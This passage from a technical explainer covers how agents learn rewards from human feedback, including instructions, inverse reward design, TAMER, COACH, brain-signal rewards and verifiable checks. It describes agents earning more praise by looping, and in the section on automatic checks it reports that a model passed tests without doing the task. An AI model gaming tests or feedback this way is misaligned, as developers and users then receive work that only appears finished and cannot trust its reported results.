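- Number of options: two, several or infinitely many.
- Exclusivity: whether the agent learns from this feedback alone or also from other sources.

Engagement affects how a program should interpret silence. If people can choose when to respond, silence may mean they are satisfied. Metz and colleagues suggest that a volunteered thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer indicates a stronger reaction than one given on request. They also expect answering a request to take less effort, since the person doesn't have to look for moments worth commenting on.

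All the types of feedback in this section concern particular behaviour, and most are explicit, so other dimensions distinguish them better. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback* doesn't fully classify the last two types in the table, so their rows apply the paper's definitions.

| Type | Intent | Relation | Observed or imagined | Time span | Options open to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
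| Approval | evaluate | one behaviour | observed | step to episode | two |
| Rating | evaluate | one behaviour | observed | step to episode | several |
| Comparison | evaluate | relative | observed | segment or episode | two |
| Ranking | evaluate | relative | observed | segment or episode | several |
| Demonstration | instruct | one behaviour | imagined | usually an episode | very many |
| Push or direction | instruct | relative | observed, with an imagined alternative | usually a few steps | two to very many |
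| Improved version | instruct | relative | observed, with an imagined alternative | segment or episode | very many |
| Marking a part | evaluate | relative | observed | segment | several |
| Switching off | instruct | relative | partly imagined | rest of the episode | two |

The person may have more options than the choice set the robot assumes. The owner can draw any route she likes as an improved version, but Jeon and colleagues' model considers only her route and the robot's.

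People generally work harder when they must imagine the behaviour, but they can then show the robot something it would not have tried. Someone who judges what the robot does depends on it to produce a good attempt. If the robot has only ever crossed the rug, the owner can keep pressing "bad" without teaching it that there is a way round.

### Six types in simulation

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) compares six types of feedback in ten simulated environments: six in which a simulated body has to move, one with a robot arm and three with highway driving. No people took part. A program with access to the true reward produced the ratings and comparisons, and agents already trained on that reward produced the demonstrations and corrections. The other two types were descriptions, which assign a value to a group of similar steps, and comparisons between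 such groups.

For each type of feedback, the researchers generated 10,000 pieces, fitted a reward function to them and trained agents on it. In three environments, agents trained on some of the types matched the expert agents. In others, including one with a swimmer and one with a four-legged body, they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Comparisons, the type most often used in practice, had no general advantage. The two kinds of description usually gave the best results, though demonstrations did best for the swimmer.

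For the descriptions, the program grouped similar steps and supplied the average true reward of each group, which a person could not do. A rating, by contrast, covered up to 50 steps with one number from 1 to 10. Equal numbers of each type also don't take equal effort, since 10,000 demonstrations would take people far longer than 10,000 comparisons. The experiment shows that programs can learn useful rewards from all six types, but not which type makes the best use of a person's time.

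The researchers then added random errors to the feedback. The correlation between the learned and true rewards fell most for ratings and comparisons, and less for descriptions. For demonstrations, it was already low and changed little. For corrections, moderate errors sometimes improved the trained agents, perhaps because the errors kept the reward model from drawing sharp distinctions between nearly equal behaviours. The added errors followed a simple bell-shaped distribution, whereas Yu and colleagues' participants also shifted their standards as they went along.

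A learned reward that correlated highly with the true reward did not guarantee a good agent. Agents with the four-legged body did poorly even though their learned rewards correlated well with the true one. Some agents with a humanoid body came close to expert performance, although the correlation was lower.

Combining the types of feedback gave mixed results. The researchers averaged the predictions of all six reward models, in one version giving more weight to the more certain ones. On HalfCheetah, a running body, the combination matched the best single type. On a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. In earlier tests on HalfCheetah with a simpler set-up, every pair of types that left out corrections, the weakest type there, did better than either type alone.

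Averaging reward models is a crude way to combine feedback, because one poor model can spoil the result. Under Jeon and colleagues' method, a program would instead look for a single reward that fits all the feedback. It could then use a demonstration to learn whether the goal is worth reaching, and comparisons to learn how much the rug matters.

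## Instructions, written rewards and unintended evidence

The owner can also tell the robot what she wants before it moves. She will usually leave part of it unsaid because she expects to be understood. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water", which a robot can obey by never moving.

### What an instruction leaves unsaid

In the room, route B and staying put both satisfy the instruction "Stay off the rug". A robot that interprets instructions literally treats all behaviours that satisfy them as equally good, so it may stay in its corner. A robot that interprets them pragmatically also considers what else the owner could have said, and reasons that she would have told it to stay put if she had wanted that.

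Reward-rational choice already includes this reasoning, because it treats the instruction as a choice from a set of possible instructions. In the earlier example, the robot is unsure whether reaching the goal is worth 10 or nothing. It assumes that the owner chose between two instructions, and it values each by the average return of the behaviours that fit it.

| Instruction | Behaviours that fit | Average return if the goal is worth 10 | Average return if it is worth nothing |
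|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay off the rug" | route B, staying put | 2 | −3 |
| "Stay where you are" | staying put | 0 | 0 |

Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, she would say "Stay off the rug" with probability 0.88 if the goal is worth 10, and 0.05 if the goal is worth nothing. When the robot hears this instruction, it raises its probability that the goal is worth 10 from 0.50 to 0.95 and sets out on route B.

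That conclusion depends on which sentences the robot thinks she considered. If she could also have said "Go round the rug", which fits only route B, an owner who wanted the trip would probably have said that instead. The belief then rises only to 0.71. The calculation also assumes that the robot knows which behaviours fit a sentence. Working that out is a hard problem known as language grounding.

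### Comments in people's own words

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let people write whatever they liked. They had 104 pairs play a ten-round game. In each round, one player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the other player, the teacher, could see the shapes' values, and after each round the teacher sent the learner chat messages.

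In their messages, teachers judged what the learner had done ("Not a good move") in 63% of rounds, described the values ("I think Yellow is bad") in 34% and named an alternative ("Top left would have been better") in 6%. They tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise and criticism as the learner improved.

The researchers then built three programs to take the learner's place. The literal program uses existing software to score how positive a message is, and keyword lists to find what the message is about. It then looks for feature values $w$ that explain the scores:

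$$\text{sentiment} = f^\top w + \text{noise}$$

Here $f$ marks the features the message concerns. For "Not a good move" it counts the shapes the learner collected, for "Top left" it counts the shapes in that corner, and for "Yellow is bad" it marks only the colour yellow.

The pragmatic program adds two assumptions. If a teacher mentions something without praise or blame, as in "pink circles", the program treats it as good. It also lowers its estimates for whatever the teacher did not mention. The third program is a small neural network trained on the human pairs' games to predict the values directly from a message and the learner's moves.

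Another 148 people then taught one of the programs live. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten rounds.

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic program | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The pragmatic program did better than the literal one, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 12.9 points for the difference. It did almost as well as the human learners, who had extra information about the shapes because they also saw their own scores. The network had trouble with negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

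Assuming that unmentioned features are less valuable suits a game in which the teacher has every reason to name the most valuable shapes. It is riskier in a home, where an owner who praises a robot for being quick may also want it to be quiet.

Language models can now replace the keyword lists. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) recruited 26 people to comment on an agent's path through a furnished grid. Participants could see the intended path, but the agent could not. After each attempt, the participant wrote a comment, GPT-4o turned it into good or bad labels for particular squares, and the agent planned a new path. Each run allowed four comments.

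At first, people wrote things the model could not use. For example, they told the agent to follow the grey path to the star, but it could see neither the path nor the star. Participants in another condition received a short guide that told them not to compare attempts or give directions such as "go up", and to refer to numbered steps or the furniture instead.

With the guide, a single comment reduced the number of wrong steps by 42%, and four comments reduced it to about a third. The agent then followed the path exactly in 25.5% of runs. It never did so when people wrote without the guide or chose between two paths. A simulated agent that received the correct label for every square it visited followed the path exactly in 25.0% of runs. The commenters could match this because they could point to squares the agent had not tried ("Go above the clock"), while the simulated agent learned only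 about squares it had visited.

These results are per piece of feedback, and writing a comment probably takes longer than choosing between two paths. Even with the guide, only 70.6% of the labels were correct. Some of the errors came from the language model, since replacing GPT-4o reduced the agent's error by a further 23% with GPT-4.5 and 30% with Sonar-reasoning. The researchers also had to write a separate prompt for each environment. Their method easily beat one that used only a comment's sentiment, but the sentiment method gave the whole path a single score, so it was cruder than the method of Sumers and colleagues, which ties a comment to particular features.

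### Instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions from descriptions and works out when a helpful speaker would use each. An instruction such as "Go left here" tells a robot what to do in the current situation, while a description such as "I don't want wheels on the rug" also tells it what to do when the rug moves.

Their example is a guide advising a mushroom picker. The picker will make $H$ choices, each in a different patch of mushrooms, and the guide can see only the first patch. The value of a message $u$ to the picker is then

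$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}}(u) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{later}}(u)$$

where $U_{\text{now}}$ is the expected reward in the visible patch and $U_{\text{later}}$ is the average over patches the picker might meet afterwards. In one simulation, a guide with a small $H$ steered the picker to the spotted red mushroom in front of them. With a larger $H$ the guide warned against blue mushrooms, and with a larger one still described green ones, which made no difference in the visible patch but mattered most elsewhere.

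People behaved in much the same way. The researchers asked 99 participants to advise tourists who would visit one visible patch and zero, one or three unknown ones. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists with only one patch to visit and descriptions to the others.

The form of a message is therefore evidence of how widely the speaker meant it to apply. An agent that receives an instruction can suspect that the speaker was thinking only of the current patch, and draw cautious conclusions about other patches. The researchers built an agent that infers $H$ and the reward together and tested it on the participants' messages. In later patches it earned an average of 0.94 per choice, compared with 0.79 for an agent that took the messages literally and 0.83 and 0.91 for two agents that assumed a fixed $H$. Perfect choices averaged 1.75 in the simulations, well above all four agents.

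The model wrongly treated speakers as caring only about the picker's choices. Such a speaker should exaggerate, for example by saying that a 1-point feature is worth 2 points, if that makes the picker choose better. Participants regularly chose the true statement even when the exaggeration would have worked better, so the agent could have inferred more from their descriptions than it did.

### A reward function as a message

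A reward function is also something a person says to a robot, and a robot can take it too literally. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer tried the reward in certain training environments and chose one that worked there. If $\tilde r$ is the reward she wrote and $r$ is the true reward, the probability of her writing $\tilde r$ is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\tilde r}}\big[r(\tau)\big]\Big)$$

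where $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy the robot would follow in the training environment if it optimised $\tilde r$. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with possible reward functions as the choice set. The grounding function translates each one into the behaviour it produces during training.

In the earlier example, the engineer leaves out the rug penalty. The robot considers true penalties of 0 and 2 equally likely, and thinks she could have written either number. Its conclusion should depend on where she tested the reward.

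| Training room | Probability of writing 0 if the true penalty is 0 | Probability of writing 0 if it is 2 | Belief in a penalty of 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare floor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Has the rug | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

An engineer might write a reward for a robot that includes no penalty for crossing rugs. On a bare floor, the robot goes straight across with or without the penalty, so the engineer had no reason to prefer either version, and the omission isn't evidence of whether they mind the robot crossing rugs. In a room with a rug, the robot goes over it if there is no penalty. An engineer who watched that happen and kept the reward probably doesn't mind.

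An uncertain robot may still cross the rug. With a belief of 0.50, route A returns 6 or 2 with equal probability, which averages 4, the same as route B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to bad possibilities. A risk-averse robot takes route B, around the rug, because it returns 4 in either case.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice, whose robot has to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava. A robot that takes her reward literally drives through the lava because her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot using inverse reward design reasons that Alice would have written the same reward whether or not she minded lava, and it drives round. In a harder version, Alice has not built a lava detector, so the robot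 has to recognise from its raw sensor readings that the terrain is unfamiliar.

The same reasoning helps when two measurements agreed during training but no longer do. In another test, some cells look like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The written reward relies on the sensor that mistakes them for the target, so a robot that takes the reward literally heads for those cells. A robot that reasons about the designer's situation infers that the designer could not tell the two sensors apart during training, and goes to a target that both recognise.

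*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method requires the robot to know which reward functions the designer was choosing from and how it would have behaved under each. The robot also has to know where the designer tested them. If it wrongly believes that the engineer's training room had a rug, it becomes fairly confident that she doesn't care about rugs, which is worse than being uncertain. A drawback of risk-averse planning is that the robot will avoid a harmless new doormat for the same reason that it avoids lava.

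An exact calculation would also require the robot to plan under every reward function the designer might have written. As a shortcut, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot work out how it would behave under the written reward in the training environment, then treat that behaviour as $\beta$ expert demonstrations and apply inverse reinforcement learning. The better the robot assumes people are at writing rewards, the larger $\beta$ is.

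More evidence can narrow the remaining uncertainty. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each environment instead of one for all of them, and the robot combines these rewards, treating each as separate evidence. Jeon and colleagues instead followed a written reward with other kinds of feedback. In their example, a simulated robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A written reward that worked in two training environments still left candidate rewards that brought the arm too close in two new ones. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining candidate produced the right movement in all four environments, though this was a single example with ideal feedback.

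### Evidence people leave behind

A robot new to a house can learn something about what people want before anyone gives it feedback. Shah and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people have presumably been walking round it, and the robot should do the same.

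The robot did not see what people did, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have produced the state $s$ it finds:

$$P(s \mid r) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s} P(\tau \mid r)$$

Suppose the owner's rug is clean, and the robot knows that she has crossed the room three times, choosing between the two routes with $\beta = 1$. The probability that she goes round all three times is 0.68 if the rug penalty is 2, and about 0.002 if it is 0. A robot that initially considered the two penalties equally likely is now almost certain that the penalty is 2.

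However, the rug may be clean because it is new. If the robot thinks it equally likely that the owner unrolled it this morning and has not crossed the room since, its belief in a penalty of 2 rises only to 0.63. A robot that doesn't consider this possibility will be far too confident. The method also assumes that people could have changed what they didn't like. When they couldn't, a robot might conclude from a pile of dirty dishes that the owner likes them there.

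People also reveal what they want by how they choose to respond. Suppose the robot has taken the first step of route A, and its owner can either push it sideways onto a route round the rug or switch it off. Pushing it gives a six-step trip with a return of 4 if the goal is worth 10, or −6 if the goal is worth nothing. Switching it off gives −1 in both cases. If she switches it off, a robot that began by thinking the two values equally likely becomes more than 99% sure that the goal is worth nothing to her.

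Jeon and colleagues call the choice between types of feedback a meta-choice and model it with the Boltzmann formula, using a separate reliability number, $\beta_0$. They tested it on a simulated person supervising a robot near lava. In one layout, every available push led through the lava, so the person switched the robot off, and the robot could be more certain that lava was bad. In another, the person pushed the robot when she could have switched it off, which was evidence that she wanted it to reach the goal. Robots that used this information chose better routes in new environments than robots that ignored it.

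The advantage disappeared if the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random. In that case, a robot that assumed she had chosen carefully drew badly wrong conclusions and lost a good deal of return. If she chose with at least moderate care, an error in the robot's value of $\beta_0$ mattered much less. Real people may also choose whatever is easiest. The owner might have pressed the button because it was on the table beside her and the robot was across the room.

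Researchers have also tried using signals that people give involuntarily. When someone sees a robot make a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic brain response called an error-related potential. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a neural network to estimate the probability $p$ that a recording contains this response. They gave a simulated robot arm an extra reward of $1 - p$, scaled by a weight, as it learned to move a can past four obstacles.

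The recordings came from 12 people, and for most of them the network identified errors with 70 to 90% accuracy. By the last third of training, arms with the brain-signal reward succeeded in 39% of attempts. Arms rewarded only for finishing and penalized for collisions never succeeded. Arms that also received a hand-written reward for following an ideal path succeeded in 54% of attempts. Results varied so widely between runs that the difference between 39% and 54% is hard to interpret. Giving more weight to the brain signals led to higher returns.

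None of the 12 people saw the simulated arm. Their recordings came from an earlier experiment with a real robot, and the researchers replayed them during training. Any information the signals carried about the arm therefore came from how the researchers matched recordings to its movements. The experiment is evidence that an agent can learn from a signal this noisy, but not that a person's brain activity would guide a robot they were watching.

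A live version would also have to distinguish surprise from disapproval, because the original experiment produced the responses by having a robot act unexpectedly. An owner who has only seen her robot drive over the rug may be just as startled the first time it drives around it.

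## Where feedback enters the learning loop

Kim and colleagues added the brain signal to the robot arm's reward at every step, so the arm learned to maximize its total reward. A program can also use feedback to estimate how good an action is, to make an action more or less likely, or to infer which reward function the person has in mind. These uses make different assumptions about what people mean by "good".

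### A loop of praise

Suppose a robot is three steps from its goal. Its owner gives +1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step back. The robot treats these numbers as rewards to add up, with a discount of 0.95. If it walks straight to the goal, where the episode ends, it collects

$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 \approx 2.85$$

If it steps forward and back for ever, it collects

$$\frac{1 - 0.5 \times 0.95}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 5.4$$

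The best plan is to walk until the goal is one step away and then step back and forth, which earns about 6.1. The owner could prevent this by penalizing a step back by more than 0.85 or rewarding the last step with more than 4.6, but few people would work that out while watching a robot.

The trouble comes from treating her feedback as a reward. The same +1 can mean several other things:

| What the program takes feedback to be | What +1 for a step forward then means | What the agent does |
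|---|---|---|
| A reward | The step is worth 1 every time | Looks for the behaviour with the highest total |
| The value of an action | The step is good, counting what it leads to | Takes the action with the highest predicted feedback |
| An advantage | The step is better than what the agent usually does here | Makes the step more likely |
| A label | This is the right step | Becomes more confident that the step is right |
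| Evidence about a hidden reward | The owner's reward function probably favours such behaviour | Estimates the reward function and plans with it |

Reward-rational choice takes the approach in the last row. Kaufmann and colleagues prefer it partly because the agent can use the estimated reward to keep training on attempts nobody has judged, so the person doesn't have to be there all the time. But the program still has to interpret the feedback correctly. If it treats each +1 as a direct reading of the hidden reward, it will estimate a reward of 1 for every step forward, and the loop will return.

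### Feedback as the value of an action

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it, and the agent has to work out which ones did. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer has already done this. The trainer considers where an action will lead before praising it, so the agent only needs to learn what the trainer would praise.

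Their method, TAMER, learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the person's feedback on action $a$ in state $s$. If the prediction is a weighted sum of features, $\hat H(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$, then after feedback $h$ the program changes the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[h - \hat H(s,a)\big]\,\phi(s,a)$$

and the agent next takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

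The term in brackets is the prediction error, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how much of it the program corrects in each update. If the person gives no feedback, the program changes nothing, because she may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

In the example, the robot learns to predict +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it walks to the goal. It never adds up future feedback, which is equivalent to using a discount of 0. With these numbers, any discount below about 0.82 would also end the loop.

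The predictions only need to rank the actions in the same order as the person's feedback would. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, TAMER treats feedback as samples of the optimal action-value function, the return the agent can expect if it takes an action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. In the room with the rug, that value is 4 for setting out on route B and 2 for route A. Any feedback that is higher for route B will send the robot round the rug.

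Knox and Stone also found that the agent often needs no separate rule for trying new things. If the person keeps giving an action negative feedback, its predicted feedback eventually falls below another action's, and the agent tries that one instead. This works less well if the person doesn't know about a good action.

### Feedback as a label

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treat feedback as a direct label on the policy: this action is right here, or it is wrong. Suppose the person gives the correct label with probability $C$ each time, independently, and the robot starts out undecided. If $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, Bayes' rule gives

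$$P(\text{action is right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.8$, three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give a 94% probability that the action is right. More praise raises this probability, but it can't exceed 1, so the robot gains nothing by returning for more praise. Griffith and colleagues report that the method handles infrequent and inconsistent feedback well.

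A lack of feedback can also carry information. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) treat feedback as a set of discrete messages whose meaning depends on the person's teaching strategy as well as on the behaviour she is teaching. Some people deliberately give no feedback as one of those messages, and TAMER would ignore it.

### Feedback as an advantage

Suppose the robot nearly always stays in its corner, and one day it sets out on route A. It damages the rug a little, but the trip returns 2 instead of 0, so the owner may well be pleased. A month later, the robot nearly always takes route B, which returns 4, and she scolds it if it sets out on route A. The action is the same, but its advantage has changed from about 2 to about −2. TAMER and policy shaping both assume that feedback on an action doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves, so they would treat her two responses as contradictory.

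MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's feedback on an action depends on how the agent has been behaving. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. For two rounds, each group saw a dog whose behaviour was either bad (straight through the green), alright (a detour) or good (the shortest permitted route). In the last round every dog took the detour, and the workers rated its first step from −50 to 50.

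| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rated the step higher when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour, so their feedback depended on that behaviour. The ratings don't match the advantage exactly, though. Repeating the dog's usual detour has an advantage of about zero, but people gave it a clearly negative rating, and the ratings for the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ significantly.

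MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method called COACH on this reading. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers that determine the policy and $f$ is the person's feedback on the latest action, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which changing the policy parameters $\theta$ makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, and negative feedback moves them the opposite way.

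The advantage works here because of a standard result about policy gradients. If $f$ were the action's expected return $Q_\pi(s,a)$, the updates would on average follow the direction in which the policy's return rises fastest. Subtracting the same number $v(s)$ from the feedback on every action in a state doesn't change that average, because the probabilities of the actions always sum to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, v(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = v(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

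The advantage is $Q_\pi(s,a)$ minus the policy's average return in that state, so it gives the same average update as $Q_\pi(s,a)$. If the person's feedback equals the advantage, COACH therefore converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. To give such feedback, she would have to know the agent's policy, which she can only estimate by watching.

The advantage of a good action also shrinks as the agent improves. When the robot picks each route half the time, setting out on route B has an advantage of 1. When it picks route B nine times in ten, that advantage is only 0.2, while setting out on route A has an advantage of −1.8. The owner can therefore stop praising what the robot already does well and respond only to its mistakes.

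TAMER can go wrong when a person's praise fades in this way. Suppose the robot predicts feedback of 4 for staying still and 2 for moving forward. It correctly stays still, but the owner, who used to praise it several times in a row, now gives a single +1. With a step size of 0.8, the prediction for staying still falls from 4 to 1.6, and the robot moves forward. Knox and Stone had expected people's standards to rise and chose learning algorithms that can adapt to changing feedback, but here that adaptation lowers the prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a real wheeled robot by rewarding it for staying. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes the robot more likely to stay.

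The same wheeled robot learned five behaviours with COACH in under two minutes each, including following a ball and going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. It learned the three simpler ones with TAMER. The test was small, since one of the researchers did all the training and knew what kind of feedback COACH needed.

A robot that acts 30 times a second also has to work out which action a person was responding to. People react to events about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so COACH applied feedback to the action from six steps earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the actions before it. For feedback of +1 or −1, that strength halved about every half second going back in time. The trainer could also give +4, which took nearly four minutes to halve, so it rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the session. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*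 (2019) used a delay of one step in a task where each step took just over a second.

COACH loses its guarantee if a person's feedback means something other than what the algorithm assumes. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined COACH with three kinds of feedback (rewards, advantages and labels on the right action). They found that it can behave suboptimally with all three, and proved that a modified version converges for each. A method that tolerates several meanings is useful because a new user won't know which meaning the program is designed for.

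### How people teach

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues studied what people mean by their feedback by looking at whether it let a learner earn more by walking in circles than by finishing. People who intend rewards as incentives should avoid creating such loops, while people who intend them as signals about which steps are right may create them without noticing.

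In the task, a virtual dog started in one corner of a nine-tile grid and had to reach a house in the opposite corner in four steps, without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, no response and praise to treats (+1).

Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop. A loop counted only if the person had rewarded every step or had separately said that a dog would like that mixture of rewards and punishments, so the count didn't depend on the researchers' numbers for shocks and treats. One six-step circuit along the path and back through the garden would have earned the dog 1.20 on average.

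People taught in different ways. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished the rest. Another 16 rewarded nearly any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, which neither hypothesis had predicted. The other eight fell into smaller groups. To check that the mixed scale hadn't caused the loops, the researchers ran the experiment again with 40 people who could use only physical rewards and punishments and 40 who could use only praise and scolding. They found loops in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

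In a second set of experiments, each person trained one dog that improved over several days, whatever feedback it got. Praise for correct steps declined, as it would if people were judging advantages, but didn't disappear. After two perfect days, people still gave the six-step circuit feedback averaging 0.67. After seven, the average was 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

In the third set of experiments, people taught programs that actually learned from their feedback. Each of the three experiments had 180 participants, who taught either a learner that treated feedback as labels or one that maximised total feedback. People could teach the whole task to the learners that treated feedback as labels. The learners that maximised feedback usually stayed on the path but often walked up and down it instead of entering the house. People didn't reduce their praise when this happened,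 and in one experiment they gave more praise to the learners that were better at planning how to collect it. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child.

The task was not too hard for the maximising learners, since simulated teachers who gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished wrong steps taught all six types of learner. The failures therefore came from the mismatch between how people gave feedback and how the programs used it. The experiments are artificial in that a virtual dog doesn't get tired of walking in circles, as a real one might, but they are good evidence against adding up people's praise as if it were a reward. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* gives similar evidence about penalties. People expected a punishment that conveys a message without any loss to the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss.

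### One answer or many steps

Ho and colleagues note that the two hypotheses make the same prediction when the learner makes only one choice, such as whether to press a lever. The same is true of training a chatbot on single answers, each treated as one action, which Kaufmann and colleagues call a bandit problem. Since nothing follows the answer, the chatbot can't earn more praise by going back and forth between answers, and the answer's reward equals its value. Its advantage is that reward minus the policy's average reward for the prompt.

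The training update has the same form as COACH's. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with score $r(x,y)$, it moves the policy on average in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

where $b(x)$ is an estimate of the average score for that prompt. If a model writes four answers and they score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the update favours the first answer with a weight of 0.75 and discourages each of the others with a weight of −0.25. The score may come from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons, though direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

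Even here, the score doesn't identify which part of an answer earned it. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The update above therefore gives every token the same credit. If nine sentences are excellent and the tenth contains a serious error, a low score makes all ten less likely.

Credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a result, gets harder when a model acts over many steps. A programming agent may take 50 steps, such as reading files, editing them and running the program, before anyone sees a result. Suppose each step is right with probability 0.9 and a single mistake ruins the outcome. A ten-step task then succeeds 35% of the time, but a 50-step task succeeds about once in 200 attempts. If the only feedback is a 0 or 1 at the end, nearly all the 50-step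 attempts score 0, however many of their steps were right.

Feedback on each step shows more precisely what went wrong, but someone has to judge every step. It also brings back the problem of the agent repeating actions to collect praise. If a developer gives the agent 0.1 for each sensible search and adds up the scores, the agent can earn more by searching longer. The developer can avoid this by asking whether a step made success more likely, which is close to asking for the step's advantage.

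In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team had people watch recordings of an agent and mark the moments when it made progress or went wrong. The agent followed spoken-style instructions in a simulated house, such as to put a tissue roll in a bathtub. The team used marks because whole five-minute sessions were difficult to compare when the conversations and tasks differed so much. People made about 14 marks per session and 5.1 million in all.

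They treated each mark as a comparison between two moments in the same session. A positive mark meant that the person preferred the later moment to the earlier one, and a negative mark meant the reverse. A neural network learned a utility $U$ for the session up to each moment, and the reward for a step was the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Without discounting, these rewards sum to the final utility minus the initial utility, as with potential-based hints. If the agent drops the tissue roll and picks it up again, it gains no net reward as long as the utility returns to its old value. The utility may not return to exactly that value, however, because the network sees the whole history.

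The agent had first learned by imitating people. Training on the new reward roughly doubled its success at placing one object next to another, and in live sessions it succeeded more than 90% as often as people did in the same role. One weakness was that the instructor's side of each training session was a recording, so it couldn't respond to the agent's actions or answer its questions.

### Rewards from automatic checks

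A verifiable reward is typically 1 for an answer that passes an automatic check and 0 for one that fails. The check may compare the answer with a known one, run unit tests, or use proof-checking software to confirm each line of a formal proof. People still choose the problems and write the tests, but they don't have to judge each attempt.

In 2025, such checks came to supply the reward in much of the reinforcement learning that teaches language models mathematics and programming. R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January, learned to reason largely from rewards for correct final answers and working code. Developers have since used checks for longer tasks too, in which an agent changes a large program and a set of tests scores the result. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly treats RLHF and reasoning models as separate topics and distinguishes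 preference rewards from "verifier-based objectives".

An automatic check usually scores only the outcome, so it does not solve the problem of credit assignment. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and get full credit for every line. It can also pass the tests without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR evaluated it.

For many requests, a program can't check the response. It can't determine whether a condolence letter is tactful, whether a summary leaves out what the reader needed, or whether an assistant should have refused. DeepSeek used reward models based on human preferences for general requests like these, even for R1. Agents that use tools often need both automatic checks and human feedback. For example, a program can confirm that an agent booked a flight on the right date, but only the traveller can say whether a 5 a.m. departure was acceptable.

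DeepMind's team trained some agents in a simulated house on rewards from hand-coded checks, which detected, for example, whether the agent had lifted the right object. Those agents did well on the tasks the checks covered but struggled when people gave them instructions in their own words.

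## Learning a reward model from comparisons

When no automatic check can score a task, developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons and use its scores to train the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed a version for deep neural networks that became the usual approach. The agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch, so people judged less than 1% of it and the reward model scored the rest.

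### The training loop

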